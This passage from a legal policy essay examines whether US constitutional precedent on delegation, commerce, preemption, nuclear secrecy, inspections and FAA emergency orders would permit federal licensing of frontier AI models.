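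Gorsuch dissented again, this time with Thomas and Alito. He argued that the statute failed even the existing test, and did not apply his *Gundy* test because the challengers had not asked for it. Companies' payments rose from less than 4 percent of the relevant revenue in 1998 to nearly 37 percent by 2025, without any change to the statute.

Kagan's opinion is helpful to anyone drafting an AI law. The statute described universal service as an "evolving level" of service, and the challengers said this let the FCC redefine its own job. Kagan replied that the FCC could pay for new kinds of service only if they were essential, affordable and widely used, and that a law limited to landlines would soon have become useless. Congress could similarly let an agency replace the 10^26 threshold or add new tests as AI models change, while fixing in the statute the harms that the tests must measure.

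The opinion also shows how judges can uphold a broadly worded statute by reading it narrowly. The statute required the FCC to "consider" certain criteria, and Kagan read this to mean that a service had to meet all of them. An AI agency might similarly win its case but be left with less discretion than the statute seemed to give it.

To show why a wider power needs more guidance, Kagan contrasted an agency that defines a type of grain elevator with one whose rules "affect the entire national economy". The Yale Journal on Regulation says that the majority, Kavanaugh's concurrence and the dissent all emphasise this sliding scale, and expects lower courts to develop it. Even Gorsuch would probably accept a law requiring the agency to refuse a licence when tests show that a model substantially helps an untrained person make a biological weapon, since the agency would mostly be finding facts. The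 majority would probably accept a ban on models that pose an "unreasonable risk to public safety", but Gorsuch might object that Congress had avoided the main policy question of how much risk to accept.

The essay *Vindicating Nondelegation Doctrine* correctly argues that no precedent prevents the Court from striking down a delegation in the future, but the dissenters need two more votes to do so. Kavanaugh's concurrence also helps the government somewhat, because he wrote that the nondelegation and major questions doctrines have a smaller role in national security and foreign policy. An administration would certainly present AI licensing as a security measure. However, no other justice joined his opinion, and a licence for an American company selling to American customers is rather different from the foreign-affairs powers he had in mind.

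### A model that never leaves the company

Suppose a company trains a frontier model in its own Texas data centre and uses it only to write its own software and run its own experiments. A federal law requiring a licence before training would probably have failed under the 1935 rule, because the Court then treated production as local even when the producer meant to sell in other states. The government would have found it even harder to defend the requirement for a model that the company never sells.

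The Court gave up the distinction between direct and indirect effects within a few years, and in 1941 it upheld a national minimum wage. In *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942), it went further and upheld a penalty against Roscoe Filburn, an Ohio farmer who had a federal allotment of 11.1 acres of wheat but planted 23, and used much of the crop on his own farm. The Court reasoned that a farmer who grows his own wheat buys less of it, and that many farmers doing so would together affect the national price.

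*Gonzales v. Raich* (2005) concerned two Californians who used home-grown cannabis as medicine, which state law allowed, and did not sell it. The Court still upheld the federal ban, six to three, because Congress could reasonably fear that home-grown cannabis would leak into the illegal interstate market and make the wider ban harder to enforce.

The commerce power has limits. *United States v. Lopez* (1995) struck down a federal ban on carrying guns near schools. The government had argued that violent crime harms the economy by raising insurance costs and disrupting education. Five justices replied that carrying a gun is not an economic activity, and that the government's argument would let Congress regulate anything. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), five justices agreed that Congress could not use the commerce power to make people buy health insurance, because the power to regulate commerce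 does not include the power to force people into it. The Court upheld the insurance requirement only as a tax.

The Texas company has a weak case. It buys chips from other states and hopes the model will improve products it sells nationally. Like Filburn, it is supplying itself with something it would otherwise have to buy, namely AI services or the work of programmers. *Raich* is an even closer match because the company could quickly put its internal model on sale, and a thief could copy the weights. A licence that applied only to released models would therefore leave a large gap.

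The company's best precedent is *Lopez*. If Congress's only argument were that a model might escape and cause damage that hurts the economy, it would closely resemble the argument about guns and schools. But a business spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run is engaged in economic activity, unlike a student carrying a pistol. *NFIB* does not help the company much, because the company chose to train the model. It might help if Congress ordered a company to build a model against its will.

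Congress can therefore very probably require the licence. It could strengthen its position by including findings about stolen weights and the commercial value of internal models, since the *Lopez* majority noted that Congress had made no findings about how guns near schools affected interstate commerce. A university training a model purely out of curiosity would have a somewhat better case than the company, though *Raich* shows that Congress can sometimes regulate people who sell nothing.

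### Rules that an industry writes for itself

In *Schechter*, the government also defended the codes by arguing that each industry's representatives wrote them. The Court replied that Congress could not delegate its lawmaking power to trade associations, even if their members knew the industry well. A year later, in *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Court struck down a statute that let large coal producers, in agreement with miners' representatives, set wages and hours for the whole industry. It called this "delegation in its most obnoxious form" because the producers could bind competitors whose interests conflicted with theirs. Congress then limited coal companies to proposing prices, and the Court upheld the revised statute in 1940.

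*Consumers' Research* shows how light the agency's supervision can be. The FCC relies on a private company, owned by an association of telephone carriers, to estimate what the subsidy fund will cost. The challengers complained that the FCC rubber-stamped the estimates. Kagan answered that the estimates could not take effect without the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given". Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson doubted that the Constitution contains a separate rule against private delegation.

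This became relevant to AI in the summer of 2026. On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for frontier models based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private non-profit that writes and enforces rules for brokerage firms, which must join and fund it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it. Three days later, according to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop.

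The idea appealed to people who seldom agree. Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both called Hassabis's proposal thoughtful. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who had generally opposed anything like licensing, thought it better than direct federal regulation. Claims Journal (2026) noted that the administration's version still left unclear what kinds of tests the body would run, who would fund it and what the SEC would do.

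*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas 2026) gives a more detailed design. A developer would have to join a private body, and its models would have to pass safety tests before deployment, even for internal use. This would be a licensing power, with the private body making the first decision. A government supervisor would approve every rule and could write its own if the body failed to act. Independent members would outnumber industry members on the board.

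Thomas argues that such a body could pay engineers around $1 million a year, which Congress would never allow for civil servants, and could update its rules faster than an agency. The President can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, and Thomas argues that a private board with long, staggered terms would be harder for a President to control. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) also defends the idea, on the grounds that AI moves faster than federal rulemaking. A year earlier, the same outlet published an argument for abolishing these private regulators that described them as an "administrative state inside the administrative state".

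In *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, Morgan (2026) considers the independence that Thomas values unconstitutional, writing that "the presidency can't be privatized". Morgan works for the Washington Legal Foundation, which has filed a brief against FINRA in *Kielczewski v. SEC*. The Constitution's Appointments Clause says who may appoint federal officers, usually the President with the Senate's consent. FINRA's staff investigate firms and enforce federal law, but they were not appointed in that way.

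*Consumers' Research* does not answer this objection. Gorsuch noted that someone might ask whether the telephone fund's private managers were really federal officers, but the parties had not raised the question. If Morgan is right, the government would also have to rebuild much of its regulation of stockbrokers, which judges may be reluctant to require after so many decades.

Enforcement is a problem even if Morgan is wrong. In 2024 the D.C. Circuit temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because the firm would probably have gone out of business first. A developer could make a similar argument if a private tester failed its model and kept it off the market for months during an appeal. Congress could solve this by making a refusal take effect only after the supervisor confirms it, but that would sacrifice some of the speed that made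 the private body attractive.

Thomas's plan is much like the 1933 codes, because the industry would draft the rules, pay for the body, and need an exemption from the antitrust laws. A supervisor's approval would not be enough to make the plan constitutional, since the codes needed the President's approval and were still struck down. Congress would also have to state which dangers the rules may address, so that the supervisor has a standard to apply.

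### State AI laws

A federal licence would overlap with state laws such as California's SB 53. Federal law overrides conflicting state law, so Congress could exempt federally licensed developers from state safety rules. But it must do this by regulating the developers, not by giving orders to the states.

The main case is *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), in which the Supreme Court struck down a 1992 federal statute that forbade states to authorize sports betting. New Jersey wanted to legalize it. The Court held that Congress may regulate people and companies but may not tell state legislatures what laws to pass or keep. It had previously applied this anti-commandeering rule to a law that pushed states to regulate radioactive waste and to one that made local police run background checks on gun buyers.

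Congress therefore could not order California to repeal SB 53, or require New York's officials to inspect data centres for a federal agency. But it could make SB 53 unenforceable by giving developers a right to operate under federal rules alone. The *Murphy* opinion used the example of a 1978 statute that says states may not regulate air fares. The statute is worded as an order to the states, but it is valid because its effect is to give airlines a right to set their own fares.

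It is less clear whether Congress could suspend state AI laws without replacing them with federal rules. In 2025 the House passed a bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. A state could have argued that the bill, like the sports betting statute, banned state lawmaking without imposing any federal regulation. Supporters could have replied that the bill gave developers a right to be free of state rules. The airline example supports that reply, because Congress was deregulating fares, not replacing state controls with federal ones.

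The Senate tried to avoid the problem by turning the ban into a condition on federal broadband money, and then voted 99 to 1 to drop the provision. Congress can often pay states to do what it cannot order them to do. But in *NFIB*, seven justices held that Congress could not threaten to take away all of a state's existing Medicaid funding, a large part of the state's budget, for refusing to expand the programme.

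## Nuclear licensing and secrecy under the Atomic Energy Act

Supporters of a federal AI licence often point to nuclear energy, which Congress has controlled in several ways. It gave the government a monopoly in 1946, then allowed licensed private companies to enter the industry in 1954. Since 1946 it has also treated knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons as secret, even when a private citizen works it out alone.

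### From monopoly to licences

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 transferred the wartime bomb programme from the Army to a five-member civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The government owned all the fissile material, meaning the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction, and nearly all the plants that made it. Private companies took part mainly as contractors.

President Eisenhower wanted companies to build nuclear power stations, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let the Atomic Energy Commission license them. A company needed a permit to build a reactor and a licence to run it. A committee of independent experts had to report on every power reactor. Mark and Scher suggest that an AI law could likewise require developers to build in safety features. A developer might have to show, for instance, that nobody could copy a model out of its data centre.

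Congress gave the commission very little guidance on when to license a reactor. The Act barred the commission from licensing one that would be "inimical to the common defense and security" or to public health and safety. It defined "common defense and security" only as "the common defense and security of the United States".

Paul Siegel, a Miami resident who represented himself, tested how much freedom this gave the commission. Florida Power & Light wanted to build two reactors about 25 miles south of the city, and Siegel feared that Cuba might bomb them during the decades they would run. The commission refused to consider the possibility. It said that no civilian company could design a plant to withstand every modern weapon, that defending the country was the military's job, and that the relevant information was secret.

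The D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal in *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1968). It called the statute "virtually unique" in how much it left to the agency, and found that Congress had intended this. Eisenhower had warned that nobody could foresee the new industry's problems well enough to settle them by statute. Congress had set up a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to monitor developments constantly.

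*Siegel* supports a broad AI statute less than that language suggests, because Siegel never argued that Congress had delegated too much. He wanted the commission to do more, and the court asked only whether the agency could exclude enemy attack from its review. The case better illustrates another risk of broad statutes, that the agency may ignore a danger. An AI agency told to protect "national security" might decide that stopping foreign spies from stealing model weights was the FBI's responsibility.

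The commission also had a reason to be lenient with applicants, since Congress had told it to promote nuclear power as well as regulate it. The judges accepted its view that making companies plan for enemy attack would "stifle utterly" the industry. Congress ended this double role in 1974 by giving licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and it abolished the Joint Committee three years later. The rule exempting companies from planning for enemy attack survives, although the NRC now requires them to defend their plants against armed saboteurs.

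### Secret from the moment of conception

The 1946 Act also created the category of "restricted data". The term now covers all data on designing, making or using atomic weapons, on producing fissile material, and on using that material to generate energy, except data the government has declassified.

Quist explains in *Security Classification of Information* that restricted data is "born classified", so the government's only choice is whether to release it. For any other kind of secret, an official must first decide that the information needs protection. The definition of restricted data also covers work by people who have no connection to the government, so a physicist who thought of a new bomb design at home would possess restricted data before any official had heard of it. Passing the design on would be a crime if the physicist had reason to believe that doing so would injure the United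 States or help a foreign nation, and the government could ask a court to block the disclosure.

Congress first considered a narrower draft, which Senator Brien McMahon introduced in December 1945. It would have left basic science free and restricted only the related technical information. Quist reports that the line between the two proved too hard to draw, and that news of Soviet spying in early 1946 strengthened the case for strict control. An AI secrecy law would face the same difficulty in drawing a line, since a cheaper way to train a model is useful both to a company making a tutoring program and to a foreign army.

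Mark and Scher nonetheless take the Act as a precedent for classifying AI research. They argue that licensing models is not enough if anyone can read how to build one. But they concede that monitoring would be extremely difficult, because people can share AI research and begin developing AI on a personal computer.

### The removal of Oppenheimer's clearance

Most people who worked with restricted data needed a security clearance, which gave officials power over their careers. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, later chaired the commission's main scientific advisory committee. In 1949 the committee advised against a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, but President Truman overruled it. The commission suspended Oppenheimer's clearance in December 1953, citing his past associations with Communists and his opposition to the hydrogen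 bomb.

A three-member board heard the case the following spring. It found that Oppenheimer was loyal and good at keeping secrets, but voted two to one against him, partly because the majority found his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing. In June 1954, one day before his consulting contract expired, the commission agreed by four votes to one. Its majority relied on his character and associations, and said his opinions on the weapon had played no part.

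The procedure was badly unfair. The FBI had tapped Oppenheimer's telephone and told Lewis Strauss, the commission's chairman and a personal enemy of Oppenheimer, what Oppenheimer said to his lawyers. The commission's lawyer could use secret files that the defence could not see. In December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the decision because the commission had broken its own rules.

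If Congress made frontier AI research secret from the moment it was created, thousands of engineers at private companies would need clearances. An official who wanted to silence one of them could revoke that engineer's clearance instead of acting against the company's licence, and the revocation would be harder to challenge in court. Judges routinely review licensing decisions, but since *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) they have mostly refused to second-guess an agency's judgment that someone is a security risk.

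### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 the government used the restricted data rules to stop a magazine from publishing an article. Howard Morland, a freelance writer with a few undergraduate science courses and no clearance, had spent six months figuring out how a hydrogen bomb works. He read public sources, toured weapons plants with permission and interviewed employees. *The Progressive*, a small left-wing monthly in Wisconsin, planned to publish his article to show that official secrecy was futile and kept citizens out of the debate on nuclear weapons.

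In February the magazine sent the Department of Energy a copy and asked it to check the technical details. According to the district court's findings, officials replied that parts of the article were restricted data and offered to help rewrite them. The editors refused, and the government sued on 8 March. Judge Robert Warren temporarily blocked publication the next day and issued a preliminary injunction later that month in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979).

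Warren thought the article might help a medium-sized nation get the hydrogen bomb sooner by sparing it some false starts. Only five countries had the weapon at the time. "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement," he wrote, because it takes a large industrial base and many skilled scientists. Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate who had worked on the American bomb, swore that the public literature did not contain the design.

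Judge Warren then compared the two mistakes he could make. Wrongly stopping the article would seriously damage press freedom, but that error could be corrected later. Wrongly allowing it "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". Citing this "disparity of risk", he ruled for the government.

This reasoning is seriously flawed because it almost ignores how likely the catastrophe is. A judge who compares a temporary loss of speech with the end of civilisation will always choose to stop the speech, even if the chance of disaster is one in a billion. Officials could make the same argument about nearly any AI paper.

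Events over the summer undermined the government's case. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found two detailed weapons reports, declassified by mistake, on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. Warren kept the injunction anyway. A group of government-employed scientists complained that officials' sworn statements had confirmed that Morland's design was largely right, which no outsider could have known for sure. Then Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who collected bomb information as a hobby, wrote to a senator describing what he had worked out, and a Madison newspaper printed the letter on 16 September.

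The government dropped the case, and the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on 1 October. *The Progressive* ran the article in November. A month later Morland published a correction that drew on what he had learned from the lawsuit.

Parker (2009) writes in *United States v. Progressive Inc.* that Warren's opinion still provides precedent. The opinion has little force, though, because a trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts, and the appeal ended before a higher court could rule on it. A House committee examined the restricted data rules in *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), but Congress did not change the definition of restricted data.

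### What the government would have to prove about AI

Warren relied on two Supreme Court cases. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), state officials used a nuisance law to shut down a Minneapolis newspaper that had accused them of protecting gangsters. The Court struck down the law 5–4 but said the government could stop the publication of certain information in wartime, such as the sailing dates of troopships.

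In *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), the Nixon administration tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret official history of the Vietnam War, and lost 6–3. The Court's short unsigned opinion said only that the government had not met its heavy burden, and each justice wrote separately. Justice Potter Stewart, joined by Justice Byron White, would have allowed an injunction only if publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people. Mark and Scher treat this as the whole Court's rule, though only those two justices signed it. Justice William Brennan's test was at least as strict, since it required proof of harm comparable to endangering a ship already at sea.

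Warren said Morland's article met the Stewart test, but his own account of the danger makes that doubtful. He wrote that the article "could possibly" help another country. That country would still have had to build the bomb and decide to use it. Warren avoided this problem by counting the speeding up of the country's weapons programme as the damage.

If the government sued to stop a company from publishing a method that makes training a frontier model ten times cheaper, it would probably lose under a strict application of Stewart's test. Before anyone was hurt, somebody would have to obtain the chips, train a model and misuse it, and most readers would use the method for ordinary purposes. Mark and Scher, who favour classifying such research, accept that a restraint would need hard evidence. They wrote in 2025 that the evidence of AI's destructive power was nothing like the proof that existed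 for the bomb.

The government would have a stronger case against a paper with working instructions for making a pandemic virus. Publishing that paper would be much closer to publishing a troopship's sailing date, since a reader with the right skills could act on the instructions directly.

A court would first have to decide whether model weights are speech at all, a question the encryption cases address. If they are, the government would want test results on the particular model showing, for example, that people without training succeeded at dangerous laboratory work with its help. It could easily prove irreparable damage, since nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded, but it would struggle to prove that harm was certain and immediate. The company would also point to any comparable model already available for download, much as Morland's lawyers pointed to the library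 shelves. This argument would be stronger if foreign developers had published such models.

If Congress expressly allowed courts to stop the release of defined kinds of AI information, the government would find it easier to justify an injunction, though it would still have to satisfy the First Amendment. Justice White emphasized in 1971 that Congress had not authorized an injunction against the newspapers. The Atomic Energy Act does authorize injunctions, a difference that Judge Warren called "most vital".

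Mark and Scher find an easier argument for licensing in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), where the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving designated terrorist groups "material support", including lessons in resolving disputes peacefully, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent. They think a licensing law could likewise rely on uncertain future harms. The comparison is imperfect because the ban covered only help given to the groups or in coordination with them, and left people free to speak independently. A developer who posts weights for everyone is not coordinating with anybody. *Holder* would better support a rule against knowingly giving a dangerous model to a particular group.

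### Inspectors

A licensing agency usually needs to check what a licence holder is doing. The NRC stations inspectors permanently at nuclear power plants. An AI agency might want to look at training records, question staff or test a model that a company uses only internally.

The Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches protects business premises as well as homes, so inspectors normally need a warrant if the owner objects. Under *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), a workplace safety inspector could get a warrant by showing that the business was chosen under a neutral inspection plan, even without suspecting a specific violation.

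Courts let inspectors search without a warrant in a few "closely regulated" industries. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld, 6–3, a routine police inspection that found stolen cars at a Brooklyn junkyard. It set three conditions for warrantless inspections. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry, surprise visits must be necessary to the regulatory scheme, and the statute must limit when, where and what inspectors may search, so that owners know the visits are not left to one officer's discretion.

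AI developers would cite *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) in response. Los Angeles made hotels show their guest registers to police on demand. The Court struck the rule down 5–4 because a hotel had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before it was punished for refusing. The Court also declined to treat hotels as closely regulated, although they need licences and must follow many rules. The majority noted that the Court had recognised only four such industries (liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards) and said that hotels pose no inherent danger to the public.

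Congress therefore could not put frontier AI in this category just by requiring a licence. It would have a better argument than Los Angeles did if the statute rested on evidence that the models are dangerous, as guns and mines are. But AI developers, unlike liquor sellers, do not have a long history of government supervision. A careful drafter would let companies challenge most demands for records before complying. This need not give them time to destroy evidence, since the *Patel* majority said that police who suspect tampering can guard a hotel's register until a hearing. Surprise inspections without a warrant would be easiest to defend if the statute limited them to a few matters, such as whether the company was storing its model weights securely.

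### The case for the nuclear regime

Scientists began keeping nuclear research secret before any statute required it. In 1940 American physicists agreed to withhold a paper showing that graphite worked well for slowing neutrons in a reactor. German scientists measured graphite themselves, got the wrong answer and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Quist thinks the German programme might have gone quite differently had they seen the American result. This is probably the best example of secrecy working, and it challenges critics' claim that scientific knowledge always gets out, although a delay of a few years was enough here because the war ended.

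It also depended on a small community of physicists who knew each other and on journal editors who cooperated. Even so, an early attempt in 1939 had failed, partly because the leading French group would not agree.

The longer record is also impressive. Mark and Scher point out that no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, that only nine states have them, and that there is no widely publicised report of any other group getting one. They caution that secrecy may have contributed only indirectly. Treaties, the fear of retaliation and the difficulty of making fissile material also contributed.

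Licensing deserves some credit for the safety of nuclear power. When a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted on 28 March 1979, the containment building around it kept in most of the radiation. No member of the American public is known to have died from radiation released by a commercial power plant. A presidential commission nevertheless criticised the NRC for concentrating on licensing new plants and paying too little attention to the ones already running. An AI agency could make the same mistake by testing each model carefully before release but not monitoring it afterwards.

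Critics blame the licensing system for making nuclear power slow and expensive. After 1978, the NRC did not approve construction of a new power reactor until 2012. High building costs and weak demand for electricity explain part of the gap, but the plants that were never built might have replaced coal plants, whose smoke kills people every year. A regulator that refuses to license a safe AI model can also do harm, by delaying a medicine or scientific discovery that the model would have helped produce.

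### Fissile material and model weights

Morland's article revealed the bomb's secrets in 1979, but no one could build a bomb from it because its readers still had no plutonium or enriched uranium. Making either takes large industrial plants that are hard to hide. Both materials can be weighed, and detectors can pick up their radiation. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one weapon, so the amount a thief steals limits how many weapons the thief can make.

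Model weights are only information, so border detectors will not find them. A thief can make unlimited copies, send them abroad in hours and leave the original in place, so the owner may not notice. The nuclear regime could survive leaks because it also controlled nuclear material. An AI regime would depend much more on secrecy, which is the part of the nuclear system that worked least well against Morland and Hansen.

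The chips used to train frontier models are a better match for fissile material. They are physical objects that inspectors can count, only a few companies can make the best ones, and a large data centre uses enough electricity to be noticed. But businesses with no interest in frontier models also use these chips, whereas hardly anyone outside the nuclear industry needs enriched uranium. Running a finished model also takes far fewer chips than training it. Controls on chips could therefore slow a group that wanted to train its own frontier model, but would do much less to stop a group from running one it had already downloaded.

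## Aircraft certification and emergency grounding orders

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can ground every aircraft of a given model within hours, without a hearing. Congress worded this power about as loosely as the FCC's "public interest" standard, but there is little evidence that officials have used it to punish critics. In its worst recent failure, the FAA trusted Boeing too much and grounded the company's 737 MAX only after two crashes had killed 346 people.

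### Certificates and emergency orders

The U.S. Code's *General requirements* for aviation safety, which descend from the Federal Aviation Act of 1958, direct the FAA to promote safe flight by setting minimum standards. A manufacturer needs a type certificate for each design. Each aircraft it builds also needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that the aircraft matches the approved design and is in condition to fly safely. Pilots need one certificate for their skills and another for their health. An airline gets an operating certificate by showing that it is equipped and able to operate safely.

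The FAA cannot turn away a qualified applicant. Under the U.S. Code, it "shall issue" a type certificate once it finds that an aircraft is properly designed and manufactured, performs properly and meets the published standards. Officials could not refuse radio licences under the 1912 Act either, but Congress let the FAA write standards that applicants must meet.

The FAA may suspend or revoke a certificate when air safety and the public interest require it. The agency normally gives the holder its reasons first and a chance to answer them. The holder can appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate agency that also investigates accidents, and can usually keep flying until the board decides. Because safety must require the action, the FAA can't suspend or revoke a certificate over an unrelated grievance, such as the trade dispute in January 2026 when President Trump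 threatened to decertify Canadian-made aircraft because Canada had not approved several Gulfstream jets.

In an emergency the FAA can skip most of this. Under the U.S. Code's *Regulations and orders*, its Administrator need only be "of the opinion" that an emergency affecting air safety requires immediate action to issue orders "with or without notice". Congress set no limit on how long these orders last, but it required the FAA to begin a proceeding about the emergency immediately. Anyone with a substantial interest can ask a federal appeals court to review the order. The Administrator therefore has broad discretion over when to act and what to order, and the main limit is that the emergency must affect air safety.

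### The grounding of the 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX was an update of an airliner the FAA first certified in 1967. Its larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down in certain conditions. The FAA approved the aircraft in March 2017. On 29 October 2018, a MAX belonging to Lion Air, an Indonesian airline, crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

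Within days of the Lion Air crash in October 2018, the FAA warned airlines that a faulty sensor could force the Boeing 737 MAX into a dive, but it let the aircraft keep flying. That December, the FAA estimated in an internal analysis that the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the problem. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people.

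The FAA was still defending the Boeing 737 MAX while regulators in dozens of other countries grounded it, as Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019) reports. On 13 March, President Trump announced that the United States would ground it too. Boeing said it had itself recommended the grounding, though it still had "full confidence" in the aircraft, according to Business Jet Traveler. In this case, political involvement pushed the agency towards caution.

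The emergency order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), banned the 737 MAX from US airspace and barred US airlines from flying it anywhere. Aircraft already in the air could finish their flights. The FAA cited new evidence from the wreckage and refined satellite tracking, which showed similarities between the two crashes. It said the crashes might share a cause but did not claim to know what it was.

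Grounding the aircraft on incomplete evidence was reasonable, since waiting for proof could have meant a third crash. An AI regulator would often have similarly incomplete evidence, which probably would not satisfy a court if releasing a model counts as speech.

The grounding lasted 20 months. The FAA concluded that the crashes had a common cause, proposed a correction in August 2020 and considered public comments on it. It approved Boeing's redesign on 17 November and lifted the order the next day. The FAA's rescission order (2020) required airlines to modify each existing aircraft to match the new design before flying it again, and also to retrain pilots and carry out maintenance.

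All these conditions concerned the safety of the aircraft. The FCC, by contrast, reviewed ABC's licences over its employment programmes while the President was complaining about the network's jokes. The FAA could have exerted at least as much pressure, because the grounding cost Boeing around $20 billion.

### Certification work delegated to Boeing

The FAA has too few engineers to check every part of a new airliner, and the manufacturer knows the design better than anyone. The U.S. Code's *Issuance of certificates* therefore lets the agency delegate testing, and even issuing certificates, to a "qualified private person". Under an FAA programme, Boeing employees did much of the certification work on the MAX on the agency's behalf while Boeing paid their salaries.

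Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated the 737 MAX for 18 months. Their report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), blamed the crashes partly on "regulatory capture", in which an agency comes to serve the industry it is supposed to regulate. According to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020), two of the main findings were that FAA managers overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request, and that some Boeing employees working on the FAA's behalf failed to tell the agency about possible safety problems.

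Boeing assumed that pilots who knew nothing about MCAS would recognise a malfunction and correct it. One of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator, compared with the four seconds assumed in federal guidelines. The company told neither the FAA nor its customers about the result, and no rule required it to, as Business Jet Traveler notes.

Deception explains part of what happened. When Boeing settled a criminal charge in 2021, it admitted that two of its pilots had misled the FAA about MCAS, and an agency can be deceived without being captured. But deception does not explain why managers overruled their own experts, and it worked partly because the FAA depended on Boeing for so much of its information.

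Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. The House staff thought this made matters worse, because a system that could approve such an aircraft was itself defective. A precise standard can still fail if its assumptions are wrong, and the four-second assumption was wrong.

In December 2020 Congress restricted the FAA's power to delegate but did not end it. When a feature's failure could be catastrophic, the FAA must now check the assumptions about how people will react before it delegates certain safety findings. Routine tasks are exempt.

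An AI licensing agency would be at least as dependent on the companies it regulated as the FAA is on aircraft manufacturers. Developers have most of the relevant experts and the computing power needed for large tests, and they know how they trained their models. A small agency might approve a model after only reading the developer's own test results. The licence could then mislead customers into thinking that someone independent had checked the model.

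The usual protections against political reprisal don't prevent capture. A short deadline and a heavy burden of proof make it harder for an official to hold up a company out of spite, but also harder for an understaffed agency to stop a dangerous product. To guard against capture, Congress would have to fund government testers, give them access to the model, and protect them when they disagreed with their managers.

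### Bob Hoover and the review of emergency orders

The FAA uses its emergency powers far more often against individuals than against manufacturers. In 1992 two inspectors watched Bob Hoover, a famous 70-year-old aerobatic pilot, perform in Oklahoma City. They later reported that he had flown badly and looked frail. Doctors who examined him disagreed about whether he was fit to fly. The FAA grounded him in April 1993. When he asked for his medical certificate back, the agency revoked it by emergency order that December.

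Hoover won before an NTSB judge, but the full board reversed the decision. In a judgment a few sentences long, the D.C. Circuit found substantial evidence for the revocation and upheld it (*Hoover v. National Transportation Safety Board*, 1994). Australia, meanwhile, had certified him to fly there. In 1995 the FAA gave him a new certificate that barred him from carrying passengers or cargo for pay. Anthony Broderick, a senior FAA official, denied that the agency had yielded to criticism. In AVweb's *The FAA's Anthony J. Broderick Talks About the Bob Hoover Affair*, he attributed the change to new medical data that privacy rules prevented him from describing.

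Two separate bodies had agreed with the FAA on the medical evidence, though many pilots thought it had treated Hoover unfairly. The stronger complaint was that an emergency order took effect before anyone outside the FAA had considered whether there was an emergency, and a professional pilot could lose months of income before winning an appeal.

Congress's audit office, then called the General Accounting Office, reported in *FAA's Use of Emergency Orders to Revoke or Suspend Operating Certificates* (1998) that the FAA had started 3,742 of the cases it closed in fiscal years 1990 to 1997 with emergency orders. More than three-quarters of these cases ended with the holder's certificate suspended or revoked, and appeals reversed only 52. These outcomes suggest that the FAA usually had a real violation to act on, but not that it needed to act at once. In about half the cases, the agency took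 more than four months to issue the order after learning of the violation, and the pilot or mechanic could keep working in the meantime. Critics also told a U.S. House hearing that the FAA used emergency orders to pressure people into surrendering their certificates, and the audit's totals would not reveal such pressure.

In April 2000 Congress passed a reform known as the Hoover Bill. A certificate holder now has 48 hours to ask the NTSB to review whether an emergency exists, and the board must answer within five days. If it finds no emergency, the holder can resume work during the appeal, which the board must decide within 60 days.

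The reform achieved little at first. AVweb's *The "Hoover Dam"* found that none of the first 24 people to ask for this review succeeded. The board's judge had to assume that the FAA's allegations were true. One pilot pointed out that his alleged violations were about 17 months old, but the judge replied that "emergency" could mean a serious situation as well as an urgent one. In another case, an airline dispatcher had sent the FAA proof of her training and heard nothing for five months, until it suspended her. The judge called the FAA's silence "quite dismaying" but upheld the order.

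Congress and the board have since strengthened review somewhat. In 2012 Congress removed a rule that required the NTSB to accept most of the FAA's interpretations of the law. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Petition for review of Administrator's determination of emergency*, the board's judge may now consider written evidence about whether the emergency is real, but must still assume that the FAA's factual allegations are true and cannot hold a hearing. An AI statute that copied the five-day deadline would also need to let the reviewer examine the facts, because otherwise an official could win just by making a serious enough allegation.

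### Which safeguards exist for frontier AI

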